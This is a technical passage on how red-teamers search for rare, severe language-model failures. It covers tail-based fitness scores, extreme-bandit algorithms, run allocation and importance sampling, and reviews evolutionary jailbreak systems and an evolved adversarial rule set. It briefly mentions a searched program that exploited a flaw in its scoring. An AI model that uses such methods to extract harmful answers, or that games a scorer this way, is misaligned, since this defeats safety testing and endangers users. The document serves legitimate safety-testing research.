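The search has to keep a candidate that produced a failure so that testers can confirm the failure and trace its cause, but ranking candidates by mean score often discards it. Question B, which gets a lethal answer in 1 percent of runs, ranks behind question A, whose vague answers always score 0.3. With ten runs, B usually gets the same mean score as the harmless question C. A tester can compute a different fitness from the same runs.

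### Scores that depend on the worst runs

The simplest alternative is the maximum, the highest score among a candidate's n runs. A's maximum is always 0.3. B's maximum is 1 if at least one run fails, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and 0 otherwise. B therefore scores higher than A in 10 percent of comparisons with 10 runs each, and in 63 percent with 100.

A high quantile, or percentile, ignores a chosen share of the highest scores. The u-quantile is the lowest value for which at least a share u of the runs score at or below it, so the median is the 0.5-quantile. B's 95th percentile is 0, because 99 percent of its runs score 0, but its 99.5th percentile is 1. A tester who sets the level just below 99 percent misses the failure, however severe it is.

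CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, is the mean severity of the worst fraction q of runs. If q is 100 percent, it equals the ordinary mean, and as q shrinks toward 0 it approaches the worst score the candidate can get. For a candidate that fails with probability p and severity s, and otherwise scores 0,

CVaR = s × min(1, p/q).

One-fifth of the worst 5 percent of B's runs are lethal answers, so B's CVaR at that level is 0.2. For the worst 1 percent, it is 1.0. A's CVaR is 0.3 at every level. B scores higher than A only when 0.01/q is greater than 0.3, so q must be below about 3.3 percent. For a failure that appears once in 1,000 runs, q would have to be below 0.33 percent. The tester therefore needs a rough idea of how rare the failures are before choosing q.

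Many papers label CVaR by the share of runs it leaves out, so "CVaR at 0.90" is the mean of the worst 10 percent. Some also define it as the mean of all scores at or above the matching quantile, as Pieraccini and Vanzan (2025) do in *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization*. That definition works for continuous scores but not for B. Its 95th percentile is 0, and every run scores at least 0, so the calculation returns the ordinary mean of 0.01. The same paper gives a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev that also handles ties. In this section's notation, with X as the severity of one run, it is

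CVaR = minimum over t of { t + E[max(X − t, 0)] / q }.

For B with q = 5 percent, the minimum is at t = 0 and equals 0.01/0.05 = 0.2.

With n runs, the tester averages the highest q × n scores. If q × n isn't a whole number, the lowest of these scores gets partial weight. For example, with 50 runs and q = 5 percent, the tester adds the two highest scores and half of the third, then divides by 2.5.

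The fourth option is the share of runs that reach a severity threshold. As before, B ranks first with a threshold of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.25, A's share is 1, so B again ranks below A.

C scores 0 on all these measures. The table gives the true values for A and B, and the chance (rounded to a whole percentage) that B ranks above A when each gets the same number of runs.

| Fitness | A | B | B wins, 10 runs | B wins, 100 runs | B wins, 1,000 runs |
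|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximum | 0.3 | depends on n | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 95th percentile | 0.3 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 99.5th percentile | 0.3 | 1 | 10% | 63% | 93% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10% | 26% | 5% |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| Share scoring at least 0.75 | 0 | 0.01 | 10% | 63% | 100% |

With ten runs, every alternative to the mean gives B the same 10 percent chance. The worst 5 percent of ten runs is half a run, so the CVaR and percentile estimates both equal the maximum. These scores solve the weighting problem, in which frequent mild failures outrank rare severe ones, but not the sampling problem, because a failure that doesn't occur in any of the runs can't affect the score.

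In the row for the worst 5 percent, the tail level doesn't match the failure. B's chances rise at first because small samples overstate its CVaR whenever a failure appears. With 1,000 runs, the estimate is close to the true value of 0.2, and A wins almost every time.

### What the tester pays for them

A candidate's maximum score can rise but never fall as it gets more runs. A copy of B with 300 runs has a 95 percent chance of showing a failure, while a second copy with 10 runs has a 10 percent chance. If a genetic algorithm keeps adding runs to its surviving candidates, they gain an unfair advantage over newcomers. The tester should therefore compare maxima over equal numbers of runs. More runs also give the judge more chances to mistakenly give a high score that becomes the maximum.

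The maximum also does little to help the search make a failure more frequent. Suppose a mutation raises B's failure probability from 1 to 2 percent, and each version gets 100 runs. The mutated version has the higher maximum 32 percent of the time, the original has it 8 percent of the time, and they tie 60 percent of the time. The mean, which depends on the number of failures, ranks the mutated version higher 61 percent of the time and the original higher 18 percent of the time. A sensible compromise is to rank by the maximum and break ties with the mean. B then moves ahead of A after a single failure, and the mutated version of B has the same advantage over the original as it would under the mean.

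CVaR has a similar limit. At q = 1 percent, a candidate that fails in 1 percent of runs and one that fails in half of them both have a CVaR of 1. This is fine for a reviewer who wants to know whether a severe failure is possible, but not for a developer who wants a failure that recurs reliably.

Tail estimates also need many runs, because most runs fall outside the tail. Zhu, Hale and Zhou (2016), in *Simulation Optimization of Risk Measures with Adaptive Risk Levels*, call the runs in the tail the effective sample. Its size is q × n, where n is the total number of runs and q is the fraction in the tail. An effective sample of 50 requires 50 runs for the mean, 500 for the worst 10 percent and 5,000 for the worst 1 percent. Their method used 5,000 runs for each of 1,000 candidates, or 5 million runs per round. That is 2,500 times as many as in Shelar and Desell's entire search, which ran each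 of its 2,000 prompts once.

Zhu and colleagues cut evaluations by a factor of two to four by changing q during the search. The search began with the mean, so 50 runs per candidate were enough. It then moved toward the worst 1 percent as it settled on a promising region. On six mathematical test functions, this version found solutions as good as the original method's.

The saving depends on early rounds favouring roughly the right candidates. In those tests, the noise followed a bell curve, so even 50 runs gave some idea of how much a candidate's scores varied. But in most batches of 50 runs, B's scores don't vary at all. A search that began by ranking on the mean would probably discard B long before it started ranking on the worst 1 percent.

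### Near misses

A graded near-miss score measures how close a run came to the failure. For a traffic scenario, it could be

score = max(0, 1 − d/d₀),

where d is the smallest distance between two cars and d₀ is the distance beyond which the tester sees no danger. If d₀ is 5 meters, a crash scores 1 and a pass at 1 meter scores 0.8.

*A Simple Distribution-Free Approach to the Max k-Armed Bandit Problem* (Streeter and Smith, 2006) describes two slot machines that show why such scores help. Both machines nearly always pay ½. One pays 1 with probability 0.001 and the other with probability 0.005, but the player doesn't know which is which. A player who wants the single largest payoff learns nothing about the machines until one pays 1, which is already the largest payoff possible.

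Suppose two traffic scenarios have the same probabilities of a crash, and cars pass within a metre of each other in 2 percent of runs of the safer scenario and 10 percent of runs of the more dangerous one. After 100 runs of each, the more dangerous scenario has more crashes only about 37 percent of the time, but it has more near misses 99 percent of the time. A search that counts near misses can therefore favour the more dangerous scenario before any crash occurs.

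This works only if the candidate with more near misses is also more likely to fail. A scenario in which two cars always pass half a meter apart, in lanes separated by a barrier, breaks this condition because it scores 0.9 in every run but never leads to a crash. Streeter and Smith state a similar condition for their own algorithm. The same source must be the most likely to exceed every threshold above some fairly low one, and its lead must grow as the threshold rises.

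For the pharmacy's chatbot, the tester could score how far the stated dose is from the correct one. A would then score 0, since its vague answers omit a side effect but don't misstate a dose. This would remove A's advantage over B, but B and C would still score the same until B fails.

### Extreme bandits

Several researchers have studied how to find the largest value when the same source can return different values. They start from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payoffs. The usual goal is the largest total, so the gambler tries to find the machine with the highest mean. In *The Max K-Armed Bandit*, Cicirello and Smith (2005) changed the goal to the largest single payoff because they wanted to divide restarts among randomized search methods, where only the best solution found matters. In a failure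 search, each candidate is a machine, each run is a play and the severity score is the payoff.

Their analysis showed that, under certain assumptions, the best strategy shifts plays toward the leading source at a double-exponential rate. Streeter and Smith found that this can be too fast. Their algorithm, Threshold Ascent, counts how often each source's payoffs exceed a threshold and favors the source that could plausibly have the highest share above it. Once 100 payoffs have exceeded the threshold, the algorithm raises it. The score is therefore the share of runs above a severity threshold, which the tester doesn't have to choose in advance.

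They tested Threshold Ascent on 169 hard scheduling problems, with five randomized methods and 10,000 runs per problem. Over all the problems, its best schedules were a total of 188 time units longer than the best known from any of the five methods. The total was 345 for giving each method equal runs, 355 for the best method on its own and 609 for Cicirello and Smith's algorithm. That algorithm usually settled on one method after 10 to 20 runs of each, and it did worse than equal division because so few runs are poor evidence of a method's best results.

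Carpentier and Valko (2026), in *Extreme bandits*, a paper that dates from 2014, measure performance by the extreme regret:

extreme regret = E[highest of n runs of the best single source] − E[highest of the n runs actually made].

The best single source is the one with the highest expected maximum over n runs, so it depends on n. A is better than B for up to 35 runs, and B is better from 36 onward. With 100 runs, B's expected maximum is 0.63, and a tester who runs only A has an extreme regret of 0.33.

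Carpentier and Valko's experiments include a source much like B. It returns 0 in 80 percent of runs, and its other scores come from a distribution with a very heavy tail. The source has a mean of 2.2, lower than a second source's mean of 3, but it is about three times as likely as the second source to return a value above 1,000 and eight times as likely to return one above 10,000. A standard bandit algorithm that looks for the highest mean eventually sampled mostly from the second source. Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, estimates how heavy each source's tail is, and had lower extreme regret than the standard algorithm.

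Later work pursued the same goal under weaker assumptions. *Max K-armed bandit* (Achab, Clémençon and colleagues, 2017) proves a stronger result for ExtremeHunter and for a faster version that explores every source equally and then commits to one. It also shows that an ordinary mean-seeking algorithm can do well if it treats all scores below a suitable cutoff alike, although choosing the cutoff requires some knowledge of how much the tails differ.

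*Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky, 2021) handles unequal numbers of runs with its Max-Median algorithm. If the least-tested source has 10 runs and another has 300, the algorithm compares the highest score of the 10 with the 30th highest of the 300. These are roughly the highest scores each source would typically produce in ten runs. The comparison is fair, but it would miss B's failures because B has only about three in 300 runs.

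Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann (2022) found in *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* that comparing two raw maxima can remain unreliable even with many runs, because one lucky draw decides the result. Their method, Quantile of Maxima, divides each source's runs into equal batches, finds the maximum of each batch and takes a quantile of those maxima, such as the median. If the batches are large enough, the chance of ranking two sources wrongly falls exponentially with the number of batches. For B, a batch needs at least 69 runs to have an even chance of containing a failure. With ten batches of 100 runs, the method would rank B above A about 72 percent of the time, while the plain maximum of the same 1,000 runs would almost always do so. The method suits a tester who wants to know which source has the heavier tail, rather than one who wants to keep every candidate that has failed.

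| Method | Assumption about the sources | Guarantee as the number of runs grows |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold Ascent (Streeter and Smith) | None stated formally | None |
| ExtremeHunter (Carpentier and Valko) | Tails close to a power law, with a known limit on the deviation | Regret becomes negligible relative to the best source's expected maximum |
| ExtremeHunter and its faster version (Achab and colleagues) | The same, with a small enough deviation | Regret falls to zero |
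| Max-Median (Bhatt and colleagues) | Exponential or power-law tails | Regret falls to zero for exponential tails and becomes relatively negligible for power laws |
| Quantile of Maxima, exploring first (Baudry and colleagues) | One source has the heaviest tail, and its maximum doesn't grow too fast | Regret falls to zero |

The guarantees in the table are meant for scores without an upper limit, such as money lost or records deleted, but most judges use a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1. Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou point out in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (2015) that on a fixed scale the usual regret falls to zero for any strategy that keeps returning to every source, because it eventually gets the highest possible score. This guarantee doesn't help a tester with a limited budget.

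Nishihara and colleagues therefore measure the ratio of the runs a strategy needs to the runs the best single source needs for the same result. They prove that for any strategy there are K sources on which this ratio repeatedly reaches about K or more as the number of runs grows. Dividing the runs equally among K sources also takes about K times as many runs, so no strategy beats equal division in the worst case. The proof uses sources whose ranking keeps changing as runs are added, which may be uncommon in practice, but it rules out a method that works well for every kind of tail.

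They also show that mixing sources can work better than using only the best one. A tester with 100 runs to split between A and B could run A once and B 99 times. The expected maximum is 0.74, compared with 0.63 for running B every time, because A guarantees a maximum of at least 0.3 even if B never fails. Maximizing the expected maximum can thus favour a run that adds nothing to the search for lethal answers. A reviewer who cares only about lethal answers should set a threshold first, so that A's score counts as 0.

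### Evolution with a tail score

A genetic algorithm also has to breed new candidates from the ones it ranks highest. Cui and Niu (2026), in *CVaR-RMD*, tested whether this works when the ranking uses CVaR. They evolved programs for packing items into bins, routing delivery vehicles and scheduling jobs on machines. Their search favoured a low CVaR because they wanted robust programs, whereas a search for failures would favour a high one.

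The language model GPT-4o wrote the mutations. The search ran for 40 generations, producing 16 offspring from the 24 programs in each. It tested every program in a generation under the same 64 conditions, which varied in problem type, problem size and random seed. A program that crashed, ran out of time or returned an invalid plan received a large penalty. Surviving programs accumulated results across generations until each had at least 512. The search ranked programs by their mean loss over the worst 10 percent of their results.

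Over 15 repeats, the final programs' worst-10-percent loss on new tests was 4.9 to 6.0 percent lower than in an otherwise identical search that ranked by the mean. Their mean loss was lower on two of the problems and about the same on the third. Cui and Niu also tried other scores with the same budget. The table gives averages over the three problems, and lower values are better.

| Ranking by | Mean loss | Mean of worst 10% | Largest loss | Failed runs |
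|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.47 | 10.03 | 15.72 | 2.3% |
| Mean plus standard deviation | 6.44 | 9.70 | 15.12 | 1.7% |
| 90th percentile | 6.49 | 9.71 | 14.98 | 1.6% |
| Maximum | 6.61 | 9.62 | 14.32 | 1.3% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 6.45 | 9.50 | 14.55 | 1.4% |

CVaR has an advantage in the second column, which reports the quantity it optimizes. The maximum did best on the largest loss and on failed runs. On the worst 10 percent and on failed runs, all four alternatives improved on the mean by more than they differed from one another, so using some measure of bad outcomes mattered more than which one. Ranking by the maximum reduced the largest loss more than twice as much as ranking by the mean plus standard deviation did, so the choice of measure mattered more for that result.

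The number of runs also mattered. When Cui and Niu stopped keeping old results, the worst-10-percent loss rose to 10.22, slightly worse than the 10.06 they got in the same set of tests by ranking on the mean and keeping old results. The worst 10 percent of 64 runs is only about six runs, compared with about 51 of 512.

These failures were more common than B's. Neither of the milder settings would rank B above A, because B's CVaR for the worst 10 percent is 0.1 and its mean plus standard deviation is 0.11, both below A's 0.3. Keeping old results would also help less in a search for failures than in a search for programs. A fragile program that happens to pass its early tests survives and gets more runs, which can expose the problem later, whereas the search discards a dangerous question that happens to get only correct answers and never runs it again.

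*RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026), another method for evolving robust programs, is a counterexample because it is meant to improve worst-case performance but uses the mean as its score. The goal is to find the program that does best on whichever problem is hardest for it, among problems similar to the training examples. A language model writes and modifies the programs. Every five generations, a second evolutionary search looks for a problem on which the current best program does badly and adds it to the tests for every program.

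In principle, each program's score should be its worst result on these tests. Liu and colleagues write that this can make selection unstable, because a single outlier decides the ranking and the set of tests keeps changing. They therefore average the results and rely on the added problems to make the tests harder. As these problems accumulate, they make up more of the average, so the method still gives difficult cases extra weight.

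In one bin-packing test with item sizes unlike those in training, RAISE's program averaged 1.67 percent more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 1.95 percent for a simple standard rule and 4.78 percent for a program evolved without the added problems. This is good evidence that the added problems helped, but it doesn't show that the mean is a better score than the worst case. In Cui and Niu's experiments, ranking by the maximum worked reasonably well with hundreds of results per program.

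Outliers are also less of a concern in a search for failures, because a correctly judged outlier may be the failure the tester is looking for.

RAISE's second search looks for failures and selects by an extreme, keeping the problem on which the program performs worst. It gives each problem one score, though, so it can find rare inputs but not tail failures. A tester could do the same with B only by controlling the random seed. The seed would then be part of the candidate, and a lethal answer that now appears in one run out of a hundred would appear every time the search used the same question and seed.

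## How should a fixed number of runs be divided between new candidates and repeats?

RAISE gives each problem a single score, and most evolutionary red-teaming systems do the same with their candidates. Shelar and Desell run each prompt once. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) evolves a population of 24 prompts for each harmful request and stops as soon as the judge accepts an answer. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evolves the text that accompanies an image, then retrains the tested model on the attacks that worked. Yuan and colleagues evolve whole red-teaming systems. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use a genetic algorithm, but it chooses each test based on earlier results, so it also has to divide its budget between new tests and repeats.

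| System | Runs per candidate | Fitness | Check on winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelar and Desell | 1 | Moderation score of the answer | None; left to future work |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | 1 | Judge's verdict, plus a small bonus for near misses | Other judges regrade stored answers |
| Shi and colleagues | 1 | Judge's score | None stated |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1 attempt at each request in a small set | Share of requests that succeed | Each generation's best gets a larger set of requests |
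| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | Weighted risk score | Judge rates how reproducible the failure looks |

None of the five averages repeated runs of one prompt. Yuan and colleagues average over different requests, and their larger second test, which corrects for a system that was lucky in its first set, also uses more requests. In *CART*, the reproducibility rating makes up 20 percent of a failure's risk score, but the judge predicts it from a single transcript rather than measuring it.

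Shelar and Desell's search drops any new prompt whose wording matches an old one, so no prompt can get a second run. They repeated each whole search ten times, which shows how much the method's results vary but not how much a single prompt's score varies.

In Shi and colleagues' search, single runs also affect how the algorithm writes new candidates. One of its operators compares a successful prompt with a failed one from the same family and applies the difference to a third prompt. If two prompts both succeed half the time, running each once will produce one success and one failure in 50 percent of cases. The operator then copies a difference that had no effect on the success rate. Luck also raises their headline figure, the highest success rate in any generation. With 60 candidates per generation and a constant true rate of 70 percent, the highest observed rate across five generations would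 average about 77 percent. This effect is too small to explain their largest gain, from 39 to 79 percent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed report success on every request for all 36 models they tested. In the 211 searches with query records, the median was 24 queries, so more than half of the searches ended with the initial population. That would also happen if each of the 24 prompts worked only 3 percent of the time, because 24 attempts would have a 52 percent chance of at least one success. The longest search took 5,589 queries, and a developer might run its winning prompt many times without seeing the failure again.

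Their checks don't settle how often the winning prompts work, because they regrade old answers instead of generating new ones. They had GPT-4 and a Mistral model regrade 365 stored answers and concluded that their own judge was the strictest of the three, but the counts in their table suggest the opposite. Their judge accepted 54 answers that GPT-4 rejected, and rejected only 6 that GPT-4 accepted.

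### Two runs per candidate against five

*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) directly compared two numbers of repeats. Two teams of three language-model agents played in a small grid world, where they could gather resources, build, steal and attack. Each team followed a written list of rules. Blue's rules stayed fixed, while a search evolved Red's rules to do as much damage to Blue as possible.

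A candidate here is a set of Red rules, and a run is one episode of 40 turns. Blue's score in an episode combines its building progress, its survival rate and a penalty for attacking its own side. Red's fitness is 1 minus Blue's average score over the runs.

| Runs per candidate | Generations | Highest fitness | Final fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 0.871 (generation 5) | 0.508 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.917 (generation 23) | 0.516 |
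| 5 | 30 | 0.873 (generation 18) | 0.825 |

With two runs per candidate, the search found damaging rules and then lost them. The average number of rules grew from 5.6 in the first five generations to 8.6 in the last five, as the language model that wrote the mutations kept adding constructive rules that the fitness score didn't reward. Kumar and colleagues attribute the loss to this tendency and to noisy scores, which made it harder for selection to remove the constructive rules. They recommend at least five runs per candidate for searches of this kind.

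Five runs take 2.5 times as many episodes per generation as two, so the 60-generation search with two runs is the fairer comparison. It used 80 percent as many episodes as the five-run search and ended with far lower fitness, although its peak was the highest of the three searches. That peak may be partly luck, since it is the best of many two-run averages. A tester could check this by saving the best rules from each generation and testing them again, which would also reduce the loss from the later decline.

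The evidence is thin because each row is a single search. The two searches with two runs per candidate differ a lot. Around generation 23, one had an average fitness of about 0.65 while the other reached 0.917. In a simpler game, where agents choose how much to pay into a shared pot, fitness in a search with two runs per candidate barely declined, from 0.822 to 0.798.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution in *Evolution or Illusion?*. They ran each of three evolutionary search methods forty times on each of five optimization tasks. On one task, the method with the worst average result across its forty searches also found the best single result. One of the methods was OpenEvolve, the software Kumar and colleagues used.

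Even if more searches confirm the result, it supports averaging only when the tester wants to find rules that are typically strong. Fitness was average damage, so a set of rules had to harm Blue in most episodes to score well. Rules that destroyed Blue in one episode out of a hundred and did little in the others would have had a low average over two, five or five hundred runs.

Oved and colleagues' experiment also suggests a third use for the budget, starting several independent searches. In 2 of 40 searches, one method found a program that exploited a flaw in the scoring by scheduling only one of 100 transactions. Red-teamers look for such flaws, although they are a nuisance when comparing search methods. At that rate, one search would have a 5 percent chance of finding such a flaw, and ten searches about 40 percent. However, ten searches that share one budget are each shorter, and Oved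 and colleagues found that the best split between more searches and longer ones depends on the method, the task and the budget.

### When a new candidate beats a repeat

Suppose a tester has one run left and wants to see a failure that hasn't appeared yet. The tester can try a new candidate or repeat one that hasn't failed so far. The better choice depends on how the per-run failure probability p varies across candidates.

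A beta distribution is a convenient way to describe this variation. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). If a candidate comes from a pool where p follows Beta(a, b), and k of its first n runs fail, the chance that its next run fails is

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

In a pool with a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the average p is 1 percent, but about two-thirds of candidates fail less than once in 1,000 runs. About one in 40 fails more than once in 10 runs.

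| Candidate's record | Chance that the next run fails |
|---|---|
| Untried | 1% |
| 10 clean runs | 0.5% |
| 100 clean runs | 0.09% |
| 1 failure in 1 run | 10% |
| 1 failure in 10 runs | 5.5% |
| 1 failure in 100 runs | 1% |

An untried candidate is twice as likely to fail on its next run as one with ten clean runs, and eleven times as likely as one with a hundred. A tester is therefore more likely to see at least one failure by spreading runs across new candidates. With 100 runs, the chance is 63 percent for 100 candidates run once each, 51 percent for ten candidates run ten times each, and 22 percent for a single candidate run 100 times.

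The direction of this result doesn't depend on the beta distribution. A clean run is evidence that a candidate has a low p, unless every candidate has the same p. In that case the division makes no difference, and all three plans have a 63 percent chance. Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988) also favored many rough evaluations, though they aimed to learn about groups of candidates.

In Broadwater and Broadwater's test of Qwen 2.5 7B, about 7.5 percent of answers were unsafe, and 86.5 percent of prompts passed all five runs in the short test. A beta distribution of failure rates across prompts, with a = 0.044 and b = 0.546, matches both figures. It predicts that 14 percent of the prompts that passed would fail at least once in 150 more runs, and 16 percent did. It also implies that a prompt with five clean runs has a 0.8 percent chance of failing on the next one, compared with 7.5 percent for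 an untried prompt.

But new candidates mostly reveal typical failures, which come from candidates that fail more often. In the pool with an average p of 1 percent, about 82 percent of candidates have a p below 1 percent, yet they account for only 7 percent of the failures that appear on a first run. This should suit a developer looking for reliable faults. A reviewer looking for rare severe failures gets more failures from the same number of runs, but few that only repetition can reveal.

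The advantage of new candidates also depends on two conditions. The first is that creating them uses none of the budget. In practice a language model has to write them, and in *REPRO* it also criticizes and ranks them before the tested model receives any. The search finds the most failing candidates by running each one about four times if writing a candidate uses as much of the budget as one run, and about 15 times if it uses as much as ten runs.

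The second condition is that new candidates come from the same pool as the old ones. A genetic algorithm breaks this condition by design, since it creates offspring from selected parents. Suppose a child has its parent's p half the time and a fresh draw from the pool the other half. If the parent failed on its only run, the child has a 5.5 percent chance of failing on its first run, compared with 1 percent for an unrelated candidate. If the parent has had 100 clean runs, the child's chance is only about 0.55 percent, so an unrelated candidate would be a better choice.

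Another run of the parent that failed has a 10 percent chance of failing, so it beats the child on this measure. But it would only repeat a known failure, whereas the child might fail far more often than its parent, as some of Angell and colleagues' reworded prompts did. Repeats of a failing parent are therefore most useful for deciding whether to generate many children from it.

### Rules for deciding which candidates to repeat

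A tester needn't run every candidate the same number of times. In *A steady-state genetic algorithm with resampling for noisy inventory control*, Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2008) evolved plans for restocking a warehouse when demand is uncertain. Each time their algorithm created a plan, it ran 25 simulations of that plan and 25 more of the plan with the best average among those with fewer than 1,000 simulations. The final plan received close to 1,000 simulations, but the average plan received only 39.

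This approach found better plans than giving every plan 1,000 simulations. Evaluating each new plan only once didn't work well because the scores were so noisy that no plan survived long enough to build a reliable average. Prestwich and colleagues also warn against keeping the best candidates without re-evaluating them. MAP-Elites does this with its archive, and *REPRO* does it with its three best prompts.

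The warehouse algorithm would be a poor way to find tail failures. Question B would have a 78 percent chance of no failures in its first 25 runs. With no failures, it would have the lowest possible mean, so the extra runs would go to other candidates.

Racing is a more formal way to save runs. It begins with a few runs of every candidate and computes a confidence interval for each mean. It drops any candidate whose interval lies entirely below the leader's, gives the others more runs, and repeats until one candidate remains or the budget runs out. This works well when a few runs are enough to estimate roughly how much a candidate's scores vary.

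Optimal computing budget allocation aims to maximize the chance of correctly choosing the candidate with the highest mean. Let σ be the standard deviation of a candidate's scores and d the gap between its mean and the leader's. For any two candidates i and j other than the leader, the method sets

runs for i / runs for j = (σᵢ/dᵢ)² / (σⱼ/dⱼ)².

If two candidates are equally noisy and one trails the leader by 10 points and the other by 20, the closer one gets four times as many runs. The leader's number of runs is its standard deviation times the square root of the sum of (runs/σ)² over the other candidates, where σ is each candidate's standard deviation. The tester estimates the means and standard deviations from a first batch of runs and updates the estimates as more runs finish. Prestwich and colleagues note that the method assumes normally distributed noise.

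Both methods can stop too early when failures are rare, even if the mean is the right score. On the earlier scale, where a lethal answer scores 100, B has a mean of 1.0 and A has a mean of 0.3. After three runs of each, there is a 97 percent chance that B has scored 0 every time, while A has scored 0.3 every time. In that case neither candidate's scores vary, so a race that estimates its confidence intervals from the observed variation gives both intervals a width of zero and drops B.

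Optimal allocation fails in the same way. The true standard deviation of B's scores is about 10, so B should get nearly all the remaining runs. But after ten clean runs the estimated standard deviation is 0, and the formula gives B none. The adaptive sampling rules discussed earlier can also fail this way.

A race can use a safer interval that assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 100. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, a 95 percent interval for the mean of n runs extends

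100 × √(ln 40 / (2n))

on either side. It is wide enough to protect B after three clean runs, but separating a mean of 1.0 from one of 0.3 would take about 150,000 runs of each candidate.

A practical compromise is to combine a candidate's own runs with what the tester knows about the pool. Starting from a beta distribution with a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, ten clean runs give p a mean of 0.5 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 percent, so the rule doesn't treat the candidate as certainly safe. Zhang and colleagues' system uses a similar approach for categories of risk. It describes each category's failure rate by a beta distribution, draws one random value from each distribution and tests the category with the highest draw. This method, Thompson sampling, favors categories that have often failed but still occasionally tests the others. A tester could apply it to candidates instead, with a and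 b chosen to suit the pool.

However, the rule of three limits any allocation rule that uses only whether each run of the candidate failed.

### A staged budget of 10,000 runs

These considerations favor giving most candidates one run, a selected minority several, and a handful a large number. The table shows one way to divide 10,000 runs.

| Stage | Candidates | Runs of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
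| First look | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Second look | 500 | 6 | 3,000 |
| Confirmation | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |

The first two stages should alternate during the search. With 50 generations, for example, each generation would run 100 new candidates once and then give six more runs each to ten of the candidates that had passed. If the second stage came only at the end, a candidate whose failure appeared then could not produce offspring.

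In the pool with an average p of 1 percent, the first look would find about 50 failing candidates. This estimate ignores breeding from them, which should raise the number. A second judgment of the transcript should confirm each failure before the candidate becomes a parent, because a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would wrongly flag about 50 others.

The second look should go to candidates with near misses and to those that resemble candidates that have failed. Rerunning 500 clean candidates chosen at random would reveal only about 22 more that fail, while testing 3,000 new candidates would reveal about 30. The repeats are worthwhile only if the tester can pick candidates that are at least 1.35 times as likely to fail as the average clean one. Broadwater and Broadwater's ranking did better than that for both of their models. It reached 2.54 times for Qwen, and at that rate the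 second look would find about 56 failing candidates. It would find fewer if the ranking works less well during a search than it did on a fixed benchmark.

By this point some candidates have had one run and others seven, so their raw failure rates are hard to compare. The formula (a + k)/(a + b + n) gives a fairer ranking. A candidate that failed on its only run scores 10 percent instead of 100, and one that failed once in seven runs scores 6.5 percent instead of 14. The tester can also use this estimate instead of the mean to break ties when ranking candidates by maximum severity.

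The tester can estimate a and b from early results. The failure rate on first runs estimates a/(a + b). If the tester then reruns each failing candidate once, the share that fail again estimates (a + 1)/(a + b + 1). For example, if 1 percent of first runs fail and 10 percent of the failing candidates fail again, a is 0.1 and b is 9.9. With only 50 failing candidates, about five would fail again, so the estimate would be rough.

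The confirmation stage measures p for the ten most severe failures, using only runs with new random seeds. A candidate with a p of 1 percent has an 87 percent chance of failing at least once in 200 runs. The tester can stop after ten failures, when the estimate is typically within about a third of the true value, and use the remaining runs on another candidate. A candidate with a p of 10 percent would reach ten failures in about 100 runs.

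The division should depend on the aim. A developer who wants reliable faults could shorten the second look and breed more candidates from the ones that fail often. The plan has a serious gap for a reviewer, because even if question B reached the second look, it would get only seven runs, with a 7 percent chance of producing a lethal answer. A reviewer who already knows that wrong doses are the worst thing the chatbot could produce should choose some questions for the harm a wrong answer could do, regardless of their scores so far. Moving the 3,000 runs of the second look to ten such questions would give each one 300 runs, enough for a 95 percent chance of exposing a failure as common as B's. For a failure that appears once in 10,000 runs, the chance would be only 3 percent.

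## How can a failure too rare for repeated runs be found and measured?

By the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 runs of one question for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that appears once in 10,000 runs. Estimating that failure's probability, typically to within 10 percent of the true value, requires about 100 observed failures, or a million runs. The same precision requires 100 billion runs for a failure that appears once in a billion.

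Statisticians and physicists study such rare events in two main ways. They make the event more common and correct for the change, or they divide it into steps that are each fairly common. Researchers have recently adapted both approaches to language models.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives one particular lethal answer to a question once in 10,000 runs, and an altered version gives the same answer once in ten. The tester runs the altered version and counts each occurrence of that answer as one-thousandth of a failure, because the alteration made the answer a thousand times as common. In 500 runs, the altered version gives the answer about 50 times. Those 50 occurrences count as 0.05 of a failure, and 0.05/500 is 0.0001, the original probability.

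This is importance sampling. Let P(y) be the probability that the original system gives answer y, Q(y) the probability that the altered one does, and h(y) a judge's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With n answers from the altered system,

estimate of p = (1/n) × Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ).

The ratio P/Q is the answer's weight. The altered system gives answer y with probability Q(y), so the average contribution of one run is

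Σ Q(y) × h(y) × P(y)/Q(y) = Σ P(y) × h(y) = p, summed over all answers.

Q cancels, so the estimate is unbiased no matter how the tester altered the system, as long as the altered version can give every failing answer the original can.

The alteration does affect accuracy. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the error into two parts. In a slightly rearranged form, their formula is

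(relative error)² = (1 − r + D) / (n × r),

where r is the altered system's failure rate and D measures how unevenly the alteration boosts the different failing answers. In the example there is only one lethal answer, so D is 0. With r = 0.1 and n = 500, the relative error is 13 percent. Plain runs would need about 560,000 attempts to match it.

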